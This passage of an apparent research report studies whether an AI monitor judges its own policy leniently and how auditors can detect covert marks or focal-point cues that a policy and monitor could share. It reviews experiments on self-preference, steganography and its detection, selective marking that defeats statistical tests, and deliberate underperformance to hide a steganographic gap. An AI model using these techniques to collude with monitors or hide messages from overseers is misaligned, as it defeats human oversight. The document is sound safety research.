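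A monitor usually reads one output at a time, so a tester has to adapt the control. The tester can collect outputs with confirmed faults of similar severity, some from the policy and some from other models, and compare how often the monitor passes each group. If it passes 30% of the policy's faulty outputs and 28% of the others', who wrote the output doesn't explain most of its failures. Repeating the comparison on sound outputs shows whether the monitor is more lenient toward all of the policy's outputs or mainly toward the faulty ones.

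### From correlation to cause

A judge may favour its own mistakes without recognising them as its own. To test whether recognising and favouring them are linked, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 harmful cases, claiming to have written the wrong answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65).

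Most of that could come from the quality heuristic, since a judge that still believes its wrong answer will both prefer it and claim it as its own. Of the four additional judges in the same paper, Mistral-Small-24B picked out its own answers only 8% of the time, Kimi-K2 67% and GPT-OSS 20B 76%, yet all three chose their own wrong answer in 71% to 73% of the harmful cases. If recognition were the main cause, Mistral should have been much less biased than the other two, although the recognition figures cover all pairs and not just the harmful ones.

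The idea that recognition causes self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who tested it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by changing how well a model recognises itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 news articles, training each model to pick its own summary from a pair. Both then did so more than 90% of the time. Across the training runs, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the test articles came from a different news source.

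Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the causation might run the other way. If training had improved the models' summaries, the judges might have recognised them by their quality. They excluded the runs that produced gibberish and asked judges to compare summaries from before and after training. The judges' average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

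As a further control, they trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length, number of vowels or readability of two summaries, or always answering "1". These models fell on the same straight line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, because the link is not limited to recognition training. But it also suggests that something other than recognition training can change both scores.

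Order preference is one possible explanation for the correlation. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the summaries were swapped, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. A model that mostly follows the order scores close to 50% on both questions once the two orders are averaged. Any training that makes it attend to the texts could move both scores away from 50% without either causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove the causal claim.

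### Training a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues ran a stronger test in 2026. They trained models to claim text as their own, then used them as judges in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. Each judge ranked every model's response to each instruction, including its own. The researchers measured how many places a given model's responses moved up on average.

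After training to recognise their own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its text 0.76 places higher and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its text 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower after five of the seven versions of the training. That could be noise, or the small model may have been unable to apply what it learned from choosing between two texts to ranking them. When it only had to compare two responses or assess one, it favoured its own text more than before, by 31 and 17 percentage points respectively.

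These gains may arise because the judge favours text it identifies as its own, or because training made it better at telling styles apart. To separate the two explanations, the team trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen 3.0 30B's text as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with text from GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS 20B. Greater sensitivity to style alone would not explain why a judge favoured the text it had been trained to identify as its own. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's text up 1.14 places, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's text up 0.33. The team did not run this version with Llama.

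So for these two models, the shift doesn't depend on the judge having written the text it favours. That rules out explanations of the shift based on a special property of a model's own writing, such as its quality. It also means that trainers can train a judge to favour a model of their choice.

The experiment leaves open whether the judge favours the text because it believes it wrote it. Training rewarded the judge for selecting Qwen's text from a pair, and it may simply keep selecting that kind of text when the question changes from "Which is yours?" to "Which is better?" This explanation also fits the differences between training formats. The effect was largest when the training task most resembled judging, with pairs in a user message, and weaker and less consistent when the texts appeared as the model's own turns. A control could train the judge to select the same texts under an arbitrary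 label, such as "type A", with no mention of authorship. If the judge's preference shifted just as much, a belief about authorship would not be needed to explain the shift.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much recognition matters in a judge that hasn't been trained this way. AlpacaEval has no answer key, so we can't tell whether the judges became less accurate or only reordered equally good responses.

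### Seeing the same action in its own earlier turn

Another approach leaves the judge untrained and changes only how the work is presented to it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the model read the work in a user message in a fresh conversation. In a second arrangement, the same work appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response. The paper also varied the baseline's wording by telling the model that it had written the work, or that another model had.

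Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference. Each model's average ratings of the same insecure patches typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the work in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. In one experiment, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch in which the model had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. When Claude Opus 4 had disclosed confidential documents, it sometimes rated the disclosure's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own previous action. Large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

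GPT-5's ratings of its own code show the harm this does. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Who rates GPT-5's code | Fresh conversation | Own earlier turn | Same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 0.99 | 0.99 |

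GPT-5 raised its ratings mainly for the patches that failed, which is why it became worse at telling good code from bad. Claude Sonnet 4 was hardly affected when the conversation made GPT-5's code look like Claude's own. Across all the models compared, ratings shifted most when a model rated its own work. Therefore, neither the turn nor the text alone explains the coding results. In the computer-use tests, however, ratings shifted even though other sources had supplied the actions.

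Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their answers in some way. They also suggest that producing an answer may commit a model to it, much as people defend decisions they have already made. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Predictability might also contribute, since a model's own text can be more or less predictable to it depending on the turn the text appears in.

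A developer can fix this fairly simply by having the monitor read the work in a fresh conversation instead of the policy's own. Tests should use actions produced by the same model as the monitor, because a fixed set of other people's examples would have missed most of the problem in the coding experiments. But the study measures how far ratings depart from the fresh-conversation baseline, so it can't detect leniency already present in that baseline. A baseline AUROC of 0.99 doesn't rule out such leniency, because AUROC stays the same when a judge raises all its ratings equally.

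The bias appeared in models that the team thinks are very unlikely to be scheming. So an auditor who finds a monitor judging its own model leniently has evidence of a failure with the same effect as collusion, but not evidence that the monitor intends to collude.

Stated authorship does matter in some other tests. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one set of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. On the other set, and with Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that labels changed the scores for identical work. A judge's own work averaged 5.16 when labelled correctly and 4.60 when labelled as another model's. The effect of a label seems to vary with the task and the model. A developer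 can avoid the risk by leaving authorship out of the monitor's instructions.

Asking a judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that reasoning helped in some cases and made Qwen models more biased in others. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about risky code and saw no consistent change.

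### Familiar text and shared opinions

A judge might favour its own model's text because the text is easy for it to predict, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. If so, it would favour another model's text just as much when that text was equally predictable.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that judges preferred responses with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, more strongly than human raters did. This held whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. Since models usually predict their own text well, a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

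If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear among texts that are equally predictable to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with nine open-weight judges that marked responses against a list of criteria. For each judge, it sorted the responses of twelve models into four groups by perplexity and measured self-preference in the most predictable group as a ratio, where 1 means none. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was still 1.48. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it was 1.03, so familiarity explains nearly all of the self-preference there.

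However, the group is broad, covering a quarter of all responses. The judge's own responses may have been the most predictable ones in it, so familiarity could still explain some of the 1.48. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own responses to give reliable figures. The study also found stronger self-preference when the judge said a response was its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on LiveCodeBench. That fits the recognition hypothesis, but the quality heuristic could produce the same result.

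The experiments with labels are cleaner evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because changing a label leaves the text as predictable as before. They show that a judge's belief about who wrote a text can change the score, but not that a judge forms such a belief when there is no label, and monitors normally see text without labels.

Familiarity can explain favouritism towards other models, whereas recognition can explain it only if the judge mistakes another model's text for its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of preference within model families, cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. A monitor from the same model family as the policy may therefore be lenient even if it can tell the policy's text from its own.

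Shared opinion is another possible cause. If the policy chose option B because it misread the passage, a monitor running on the same model may misread it in the same way and approve the answer because it believes the answer is correct. When Mahbub and Feng rewrote the competing answer in the judge's own style, the judges favoured their own wrong answers more, apparently because the only difference left was which answer they agreed with.

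To set each judge's opinion against its writing style, Mahbub and Feng had the judge write a reason for its competitor's option and the competitor write one for the judge's option. The judge then chose between its original option, defended in the competitor's words, and the option it had rejected, defended in its own. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's option, which was correct, while the two smaller judges became more likely to keep their original wrong answer.

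This suggests that the larger judges respond to their own way of writing as well as to their own opinions. But a strong model may also argue more convincingly for the correct option than its competitor, and the judge may have followed the better argument.

Roytburg and colleagues came closer to holding opinion constant. In one version of their control, they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge would agree equally with both. The estimates were less precise but consistent with the main results. Shared opinion therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the excess in the larger judges. But this control can't separate recognition from familiarity, because the judge's own wording is usually also the wording it predicts best.

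## Detecting marks that depend on a shared secret

An auditor who doesn't have the shared key can still look for a mark's effects. Marked texts may differ statistically from the policy's ordinary texts, and the monitor may extract information from them that a comparable model without the key does not.

### How many texts an auditor needs

To find a mark from the text alone, the auditor compares the suspect texts with the cover distribution, meaning the policy's unmarked writing. For example, a summary might open half of a policy's ordinary reports and 57% of its marked ones. A single report then gives almost no evidence. If the policy marks half of its reports, and the auditor guesses "marked" for those that open with a summary and "unmarked" for the rest, the auditor is right only 53.5% of the time.

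Many reports together are better evidence, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence determines how many the auditor needs. It measures how far apart two distributions are:

D = Σ P_cover(x) ln [P_cover(x) / P_marked(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible text x. If the opening is the only difference, D in the example is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.43), or about 0.01 nats per text.

Christian Cachin made this divergence the standard measure of how secure a hidden message is. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that a system is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. They write the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which makes little difference when the distributions are close. The version above is the one that determines how often an auditor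 misses a mark.

To see why, take ln [P_cover(x) / P_marked(x)] for each text and add up the results over n independent texts. If the policy isn't marking anything, the total will be about nD. A policy that is marking its texts can produce the same batch by chance, but if the batch has a total of L, it is e^(−L) times as likely to come from marked writing as from unmarked writing. Marked writing therefore reaches a total of nD or more with a probability of at most e^(−nD), which gives the rule

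chance of missing the mark ≈ exp(−nD)

A 5% chance of missing the mark requires n = ln(20)/D texts, which is about 300 for D = 0.01 and about 3,000 for D = 0.001. If D = 0, the exponential stays at 1 for every n, so no number of texts is enough.

The rule is optimistic for small batches. An auditor who required a total of at least nD to clear the policy would wrongly accuse it about half the time, because half of all unmarked batches fall below the average. Accepting lower totals reduces false alarms but misses more marks. In the example, an auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would miss the mark about 21% of the time with 300 reports, and would need about 550 reports to miss it only 5% of the time.

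Selective marking is far harder for an auditor to detect. In the invented example from the start of this report, the policy marked only its 10 faulty outputs out of 1,000. If an auditor sampled from all 1,000, the share that opened with a summary would be 50.07% instead of 50%. The divergence D would be about one millionth of a nat, and the auditor would need three million texts under the rule. Diluting the mark a hundredfold multiplies the number of texts needed by ten thousand, because D shrinks with the square of the difference when the difference is small. The auditor can avoid this by testing outputs with confirmed faults separately, but only after someone has found enough of them.

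All of these figures assume that the auditor knows which feature to check. If the auditor tests 1,000 features at a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 will trigger false alarms even if the policy leaves no mark. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms, but then the auditor needs more texts to find a real mark.

### Marks that leave no statistical trace

A sender can in principle reduce D to zero. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, studied systems in which texts with a message have the same probability distribution as texts without one, so no statistical test can reliably detect the message. Anyone with the key can still find the mark, but to everyone else the choices that carry it look like ordinary variation in the policy's writing.

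Perfect security requires every combination of words to appear as often as it would without the mark, so matching the frequency of opening summaries isn't enough. The sender therefore needs to know its own probabilities exactly. A language model computes them as it writes, and Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 construction as evidence that perfect security is achievable in practice.

But a policy that just writes text doesn't normally control how the software picks words from its probabilities. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods with strong security guarantees require this control during deployment. Without it, a policy has to imitate its ordinary writing by judgement, and any error makes D greater than zero. Tools could make this easier. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which access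 to tools helped models carry out sophisticated hidden communication. It also cites statistical flaws found in implementations of methods that are secure in theory, so a proof of security doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation is undetectable.

### Why auditors rarely have a clean comparison

Even an imperfect mark can be hard to find if the auditor doesn't know what the policy's unmarked writing looks like. In classical steganography, the communication channel often fixes the cover distribution. An auditor of digital photographs, for example, can take new photographs with the same camera. A language model determines its own cover distribution, so the auditor would need text from the model that is known to be unmarked. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the auditor can't tell which texts are unmarked without already being able to detect the mark.

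Other models are a poor substitute, since normal writing varies a lot between models and training methods. An earlier version of the same model seems better, though further training changes a model's writing even when nobody is hiding anything. Westphal and colleagues cite work in which training models to hide information changed their output no more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

Some auditors skip the comparison and ask another model whether the text looks suspicious. This can miss a carefully made mark, which looks normal, or flag odd wording that is a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model was encoding anything.

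### Comparing two readers of the same text

Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by looking at what readers can do with a text. A hidden message is normally meant to help someone do something, so a reader with the code should benefit more from the text than a similar reader without it. This difference can exist even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

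In their framework, the sender writes the text and the receiver is the model suspected of having the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have it. The auditor gives both readers the same task, once with the text and once without, and measures how much the text helps each of them. This gain is the text's usable information for that reader:

I = best score with the text − best score without it

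An encrypted document can contain the complete answer to a question but no usable information for someone without the key. If a text makes a reader's answers worse, its usable information counts as zero, because the reader could have ignored the text.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. Dividing by the receiver's gain makes results from different tasks easier to compare:

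normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

A gap of 0 means that both readers gained equally, and a gap of 1 means that only the receiver gained anything.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to follow a coin through a series of flips and work out which side ended up showing. The first version reasoned in plain words, the second replaced "heads" and "tails" with one code word each, and the third used two code words for each side. A reader then received a model's reasoning and had to answer without any reasoning of its own. The model that wrote the reasoning also acted as the receiver.

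The model with four code words gained 52 percentage points in accuracy from reading its own reasoning. The model with two code words gained 37 points from the same reasoning, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. With the plain model as sentinel, the gap was 0.92, which implies that the plain model gained only about 4 points. When a model served as its own sentinel, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

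The number of code words the sentinel lacks doesn't predict the gap. The gap was 0.70 when the two-word model was the receiver and the plain model was the sentinel. The sentinel lacked two code words there, as it did when the gap was 0.29, but in the 0.29 case it already had one code word for each side and could probably infer the others from context. An auditor therefore has to measure what the sentinel can do rather than rely on a description of the code.

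The evidence for the method comes from codes that the researchers planted themselves, and anyone who knew what to look for could see those codes in the text. The argument implies that the method can also catch a statistically perfect mark, but the experiments did not test this.

### When the comparison is possible

The auditor must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and observe their responses without real-world harm, for example by running a model's commands in a sealed test environment. The hidden message must also have an effect soon enough for the test to detect it, which rules out an instruction that the receiver reads today and acts on next month.

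A monitor usually meets these conditions. The policy's outputs are stored texts, nobody has to act on the monitor's score during a test, and the score comes immediately. An exception would be a mark that prompts the monitor to do something later, such as scoring a future task leniently, in a system where the monitor keeps notes between tasks.

The method has a problem with monitors that it doesn't have with coin flips. A colluding monitor uses the mark to pass faulty outputs. If the task is to find those outputs, which is the obvious choice, the monitor will do worse than the sentinel, and the steganographic gap will be negative even though the monitor has read the mark perfectly.

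An auditor of monitors should therefore look for a shortfall as well as an advantage. A shortfall is weaker evidence of a shared secret, because a monitor that is bad at the task or favours its own model's work will also pass faulty outputs. Asking the monitor which outputs the policy marked would be a cleaner test, but a colluding monitor would probably give a wrong answer.

### Choosing the sentinel

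A sentinel that is weaker than the receiver can produce a gap even when there is no hidden message. If the policy writes a proof that is too difficult for the sentinel, the receiver will gain more from the text only because it is better at mathematics. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with strong sentinels is better evidence of a code.

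An unfamiliar style can have the same effect. In one of their tests, a sentinel that had learned to judge short, bulleted loan summaries was right only 48% of the time on long, analytical ones. When they had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to the roughly 70% possible without the code, so most of the excess gap had come from the style.

Sentinels also do better when they reason for longer. When Anwar and colleagues had two untrained models do this with the coin-flip texts that used two code words, the gap shrank, and the models more often worked out what the code words meant. A simple code could therefore seem better hidden than it is if the sentinel has to answer quickly.

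The most capable sentinel available is often another copy of the policy, but whether it can serve depends on how the policy and the monitor got the secret. If the secret was in their instructions, a copy without those instructions is an excellent sentinel. If they learned it in training, every copy has it, so the gap between the monitor and the sentinel disappears even though the mark works.

Sentinels from the same model family as the policy may have part of the same problem. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family could partly decode the text because of shared tendencies, but that stricter safeguards in the newer models may also have contributed. An auditor who suspects a secret learned in training should use at least one sentinel from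 another developer and check separately that it is good enough at the task.

### Choosing the task

The same text can show a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar and colleagues used a cipher that scrambled the words in solutions to math problems but not the numbers. Sentinels could still get the right answer from the numbers, so the gap on that task was near zero. When the task was to say whether the solution mentioned being part of an evaluation, the gap rose sharply as the cipher scrambled more words.

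Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them. Such a message must be useless for all of those tasks, so adding tasks never makes it easier for the sender to hide a message. They also prove that a message can leave no gap in a test and still be useful in deployment, if the receiver needs another fact to use it and the test lacks that fact. Test conditions should therefore match deployment as closely as possible.

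The steganographic gap's dependence on a task can also be an advantage. A statistical test might flag a watermark, a hidden pattern that many developers consider using to identify text as machine-written, but a watermark doesn't affect the gap unless it helps the receiver with the chosen task. A single hidden bit that means "pass this one" is very hard to find statistically, but it could have a large effect on the monitor's verdict.

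The gap also fails to detect codes that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications. The right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries were not allowed to mention. The model learned to write favourably about one nationality and unfavourably about the other. Its untrained base version read the tone just as well, and both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1, because the base version gained twice as much from the summaries as the trained model did. A signal that works without prior agreement could leave no gap for the same reason.

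A receiver that knows about the test can also hide the gap by underperforming on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored the text would look odd. To be convincing, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel. That is difficult if the auditor keeps the sentinel's identity secret or uses several sentinels, though a capable model might still guess roughly how well the sentinel does.

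### The paraphrase-and-distil test

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2025. It is also based on what a text enables a model to do. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other frontier developer had publicly reported testing its models for encoded reasoning.

The test is meant to determine whether a model that improved at a task through reinforcement learning now relies on a code in its reasoning. The tester collects reasoning that led to correct answers and has another model paraphrase it to try to remove any code. The tester then takes two copies of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and trains one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases, a step called distillation. If both copies do equally well on new problems, the tester concludes that the improvement didn't depend on a code.

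Equal results could also occur because the code survived the paraphrasing, so both copies could learn it, or because the base model couldn't learn the code from a limited number of examples, so neither copy benefited. Unequal results are ambiguous too, because the paraphraser may have dropped genuine reasoning steps or made the text harder to learn from. Anwar and colleagues note that Roger himself acknowledged such problems.

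They also tested the paraphrasing step but not the distillation. They trained a model to hide a fact about each applicant in loan summaries, using six different codes. With instructions adapted from Roger's, the paraphraser completely disrupted only one code. With more aggressive instructions it disrupted four, but the other two survived almost intact because the meaning of the text carried them. The aggressive version also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one, it presented a year's expenses as a month's, making them look twelve times as high.

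The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points. The comparison favours the gap, because the researchers already knew which task would expose the hidden fact. They acknowledge that codes a model develops by itself may be less tidy than planted ones and easier to disrupt by paraphrasing. A clean result from the paraphrase-and-distil test can therefore be wrong, but the experiment doesn't measure how often.

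A more basic limitation is that the test detects a code only if the code helps the model solve the problem. A mark that means "pass this one" to a monitor doesn't help the model write better code or do better mathematics, so both distilled copies would perform equally well with or without it. Anthropic designed the test for encoded reasoning, and a good result is only weak evidence that a policy isn't sending signals to a monitor.

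Detectors that read a model's internal activations have had mixed success. Westphal and colleagues report that models trained against such detectors defeated them, but that better-designed test data then restored detection.

### How well current models hide messages

All of this matters only if models can use a shared code. Anwar and colleagues describe this ability as still at an early stage, citing a 2025 evaluation of frontier models by Zolkowski and colleagues. Those models could reason in simple codes when told to, but they did worse as the text became longer or more complex.

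In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues measured how reliably three newer models could pass messages through ordinary-looking answers. Each model wrote 2,400 answers to everyday requests, using an encoding rule to hide a phrase of one to four words in each. A separate instance of the same model, which also knew the rule, then tried to recover the phrase. A program independently checked whether it could reconstruct the phrase from the answer.

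| Model | Phrases the reader recovered | Success rate | Answers in which the program found the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 2,140 | 89% | 71.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1,411 | 59% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 | 53% | 49.8% |

These are all fairly small models, so the figures don't show what their developers' strongest models can do. The figures also measure only whether the reader recovered the phrase, not how well it was hidden. Some answers contained the encoded message as a visible string of characters, which a human reviewer could easily notice.

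However, the writer had to transmit a whole phrase, which is harder than marking a faulty output with a single bit. A model that fails to transmit a 20-character phrase might still manage to signal yes or no. But the experiment gave the models their code, whereas a policy and a monitor would first have to acquire one.

The reader's success rate isn't a reliable guide to whether a message is present. In 168 answers, the program found the phrase but the reader missed it. In another 946, the reader recovered the phrase but the program found neither the phrase nor any encoding it checked for. The reader may have guessed the phrase in some of those answers, and others may have used patterns that the program didn't cover.

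Guessing seems to play some part. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of a hidden phrase, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, much as a person reads past a typo. But when they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly reading the message.

The program's results also show how much finding hidden phrases depends on knowing which patterns to check for. The program at first checked only for the patterns that most obviously matched the rules, and it found hidden phrases in 42.8% of Gemini's answers, the lowest rate of the three models. The researchers then added six patterns that they had noticed in the answers but that the rules didn't explicitly specify. The rate for the same answers rose to 71.0%, the highest of the three. An auditor who knew the rules but checked only for the obvious patterns would have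 missed the hidden phrases in more than a quarter of Gemini's answers, and an auditor who didn't know the rules would have done even worse.

A model can know the rule and still fail to recover the hidden phrases. The researchers gave all three models the same 158 answers, nearly all written by Gemini, with phrases hidden in the same way. Gemini recovered 157 of them, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 only one. If an auditor had used Claude as the sentinel for Gemini, the steganographic gap would have been very large, even though both models had the rule. In a separate set of 72 answers, detailed instructions on how to extract the phrases raised Claude's score from 5 to 57. This suggests that Claude had mostly lacked the skill to apply the rule, which a steganographic gap can't distinguish from not knowing the secret.

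## Detecting cues that need no prior agreement

A focal-point cue has no key for an auditor to find, but the auditor can try to reproduce the cue with another copy of the model. How well this works depends on what makes a choice obvious to two copies, and on whether other readers notice it too.

### Why two people pick the same thing

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed on a meeting place. He can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place that each believes the other will also find obvious.

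Reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem of coordinating without prior agreement. In a simple example, two players choose heads or tails without talking, and both win a prize if they match.

| | The other player picks heads | The other player picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| You pick heads | Both win | Nobody wins |
| You pick tails | Nobody wins | Both win |

Each player does best by picking whichever of heads or tails they expect the other to pick. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. The rules treat heads and tails identically, so any argument for one works equally well for the other. If each player flips a coin to decide, they match half the time.

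People do better than that. In Schelling's informal sample, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time. The prizes don't favour heads, so people presumably lean towards it because they are used to hearing it first.

Even a slight lean can be enough for two players to match their choices if they know about it. If everyone picks heads 55% of the time, two players match only 50.5% of the time. A player who knows about the lean does best by always picking heads, so two players who both know about it always match.

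Both players must share the habit. Schelling also asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't communicate, and a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. In the 2005 interview *Thomas Schelling*, he told Steelman that many of the respondents were Yale students, at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples therefore met in New York, and their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students he asked almost never gave that answer.

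When people need to match each other's choices, they may not pick their favourites. According to Schelling, people asked to name any positive number tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. If they have to match each other, they most often say 1, because there are too many favourites to choose between but only one smallest number.

Schelling concluded that nobody can work out by pure reasoning which hints two people will both understand, just as nobody can prove that a joke is funny without trying it on someone. Likewise, an auditor can't derive a list of possible cues from theory but can run the model and see what it chooses.

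### Why copies of a model have an advantage

Two copies of a model had the same training, so they should tend to make the same choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes a way to test this. Two copies play a single round with no communication and no history, and the experimenters compare their score with the score expected from independent random choices in equilibrium. A higher score means they are coordinating through something they already share.

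Different models also tend to give the same answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models answered questions on 12 topics, and even pairs of different models agreed substantially more often than people, who agreed 14% of the time. Models whose ordinary answers agreed more often were also better at coordinating on purpose. In a version of the game that called for different answers, different models still matched 9% of the time, and copies of one model had more trouble avoiding each other's choices, matching considerably more often.

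*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* has the most detailed comparison with people. It reused 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each with about 50 participants. Some instructions asked for any answer, and others asked for the answer that a partner would also choose. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

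The study scored agreement with the normalised coordination index:

NCI = m × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where m is the number of options, n is the number of answers, and nⱼ is the number of answers that chose option j. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match. Random answers give an index of about 1, and if there are five options and everyone chooses the same one, the index is 5.

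| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any answer | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any answer | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to match than when they were just picking, while the models agreed nearly as much when just picking. Most of the models' coordination therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than from thinking about the partner. An auditor may be able to infer much of what a copy would choose when coordinating from its ordinary choices.

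The Llama column combines three models and the Qwen column two. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions. More reasoning did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options.

The wording of the instructions can change which option is focal. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the instructions recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada.

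The same study tested coordination between players whose interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table game, two players assign each disc on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. With five discs, only 32 of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices avoid every dispute.

GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B each earned about 28.5 points on average when playing against the recorded choices of human players. But the human side earned 18.8 points with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, which was better at avoiding disputes. More reasoning again made no clear difference.

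A third experiment, on 65 cases of missing hikers, shows that capable models can disagree about what stands out. GPT-5.5 judged that 36 of the hikers were found near a salient feature such as a trail junction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview counted only 19. Prompts about salient places improved a model's guesses of a hiker's location by about 200 metres in those 19 cases, but by only 11 metres across all 65.

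### A signalling game between isolated copies

In these games, the players choose from a list. A policy marking its work has no list, so it has to invent a cue, and the cue works only if the monitor notices it. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this with seven models, in experiments that ended in May 2026.

One copy, the sender, received two words, was told which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate copy, the receiver, saw the words and descriptions and had to name the target. It could not see the sender's conversation, and nobody had suggested a method of signalling to either copy.

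The experimenters used 300 word pairs: 100 of near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", 100 of abstract words, and 100 of concrete words such as "vessel" and "hotel". The type of word made little difference for most models.

Each pair came up twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that guesses at random succeeds 25% of the time. One that always names the first word is right once and wrong once, so it scores zero. The double-pass score is also lower than the receivers' accuracy on single trials. If both passes are equally hard and independent, a score of 64% means the receiver is right on 80% of single trials.

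In the free condition, the sender could write anything, and many senders stated which word was the target. In the constrained condition, the experimenters told the sender to hide its signal from the inspector, a separate model that reviewed the text and knew nothing about the game. The filtered score counts a trial as a failure if the inspector flagged the text.

| Model | Free | Constrained | Filtered |
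|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.00% | 96.33% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 65.00% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 53.67% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 24.00% | 23.33% |
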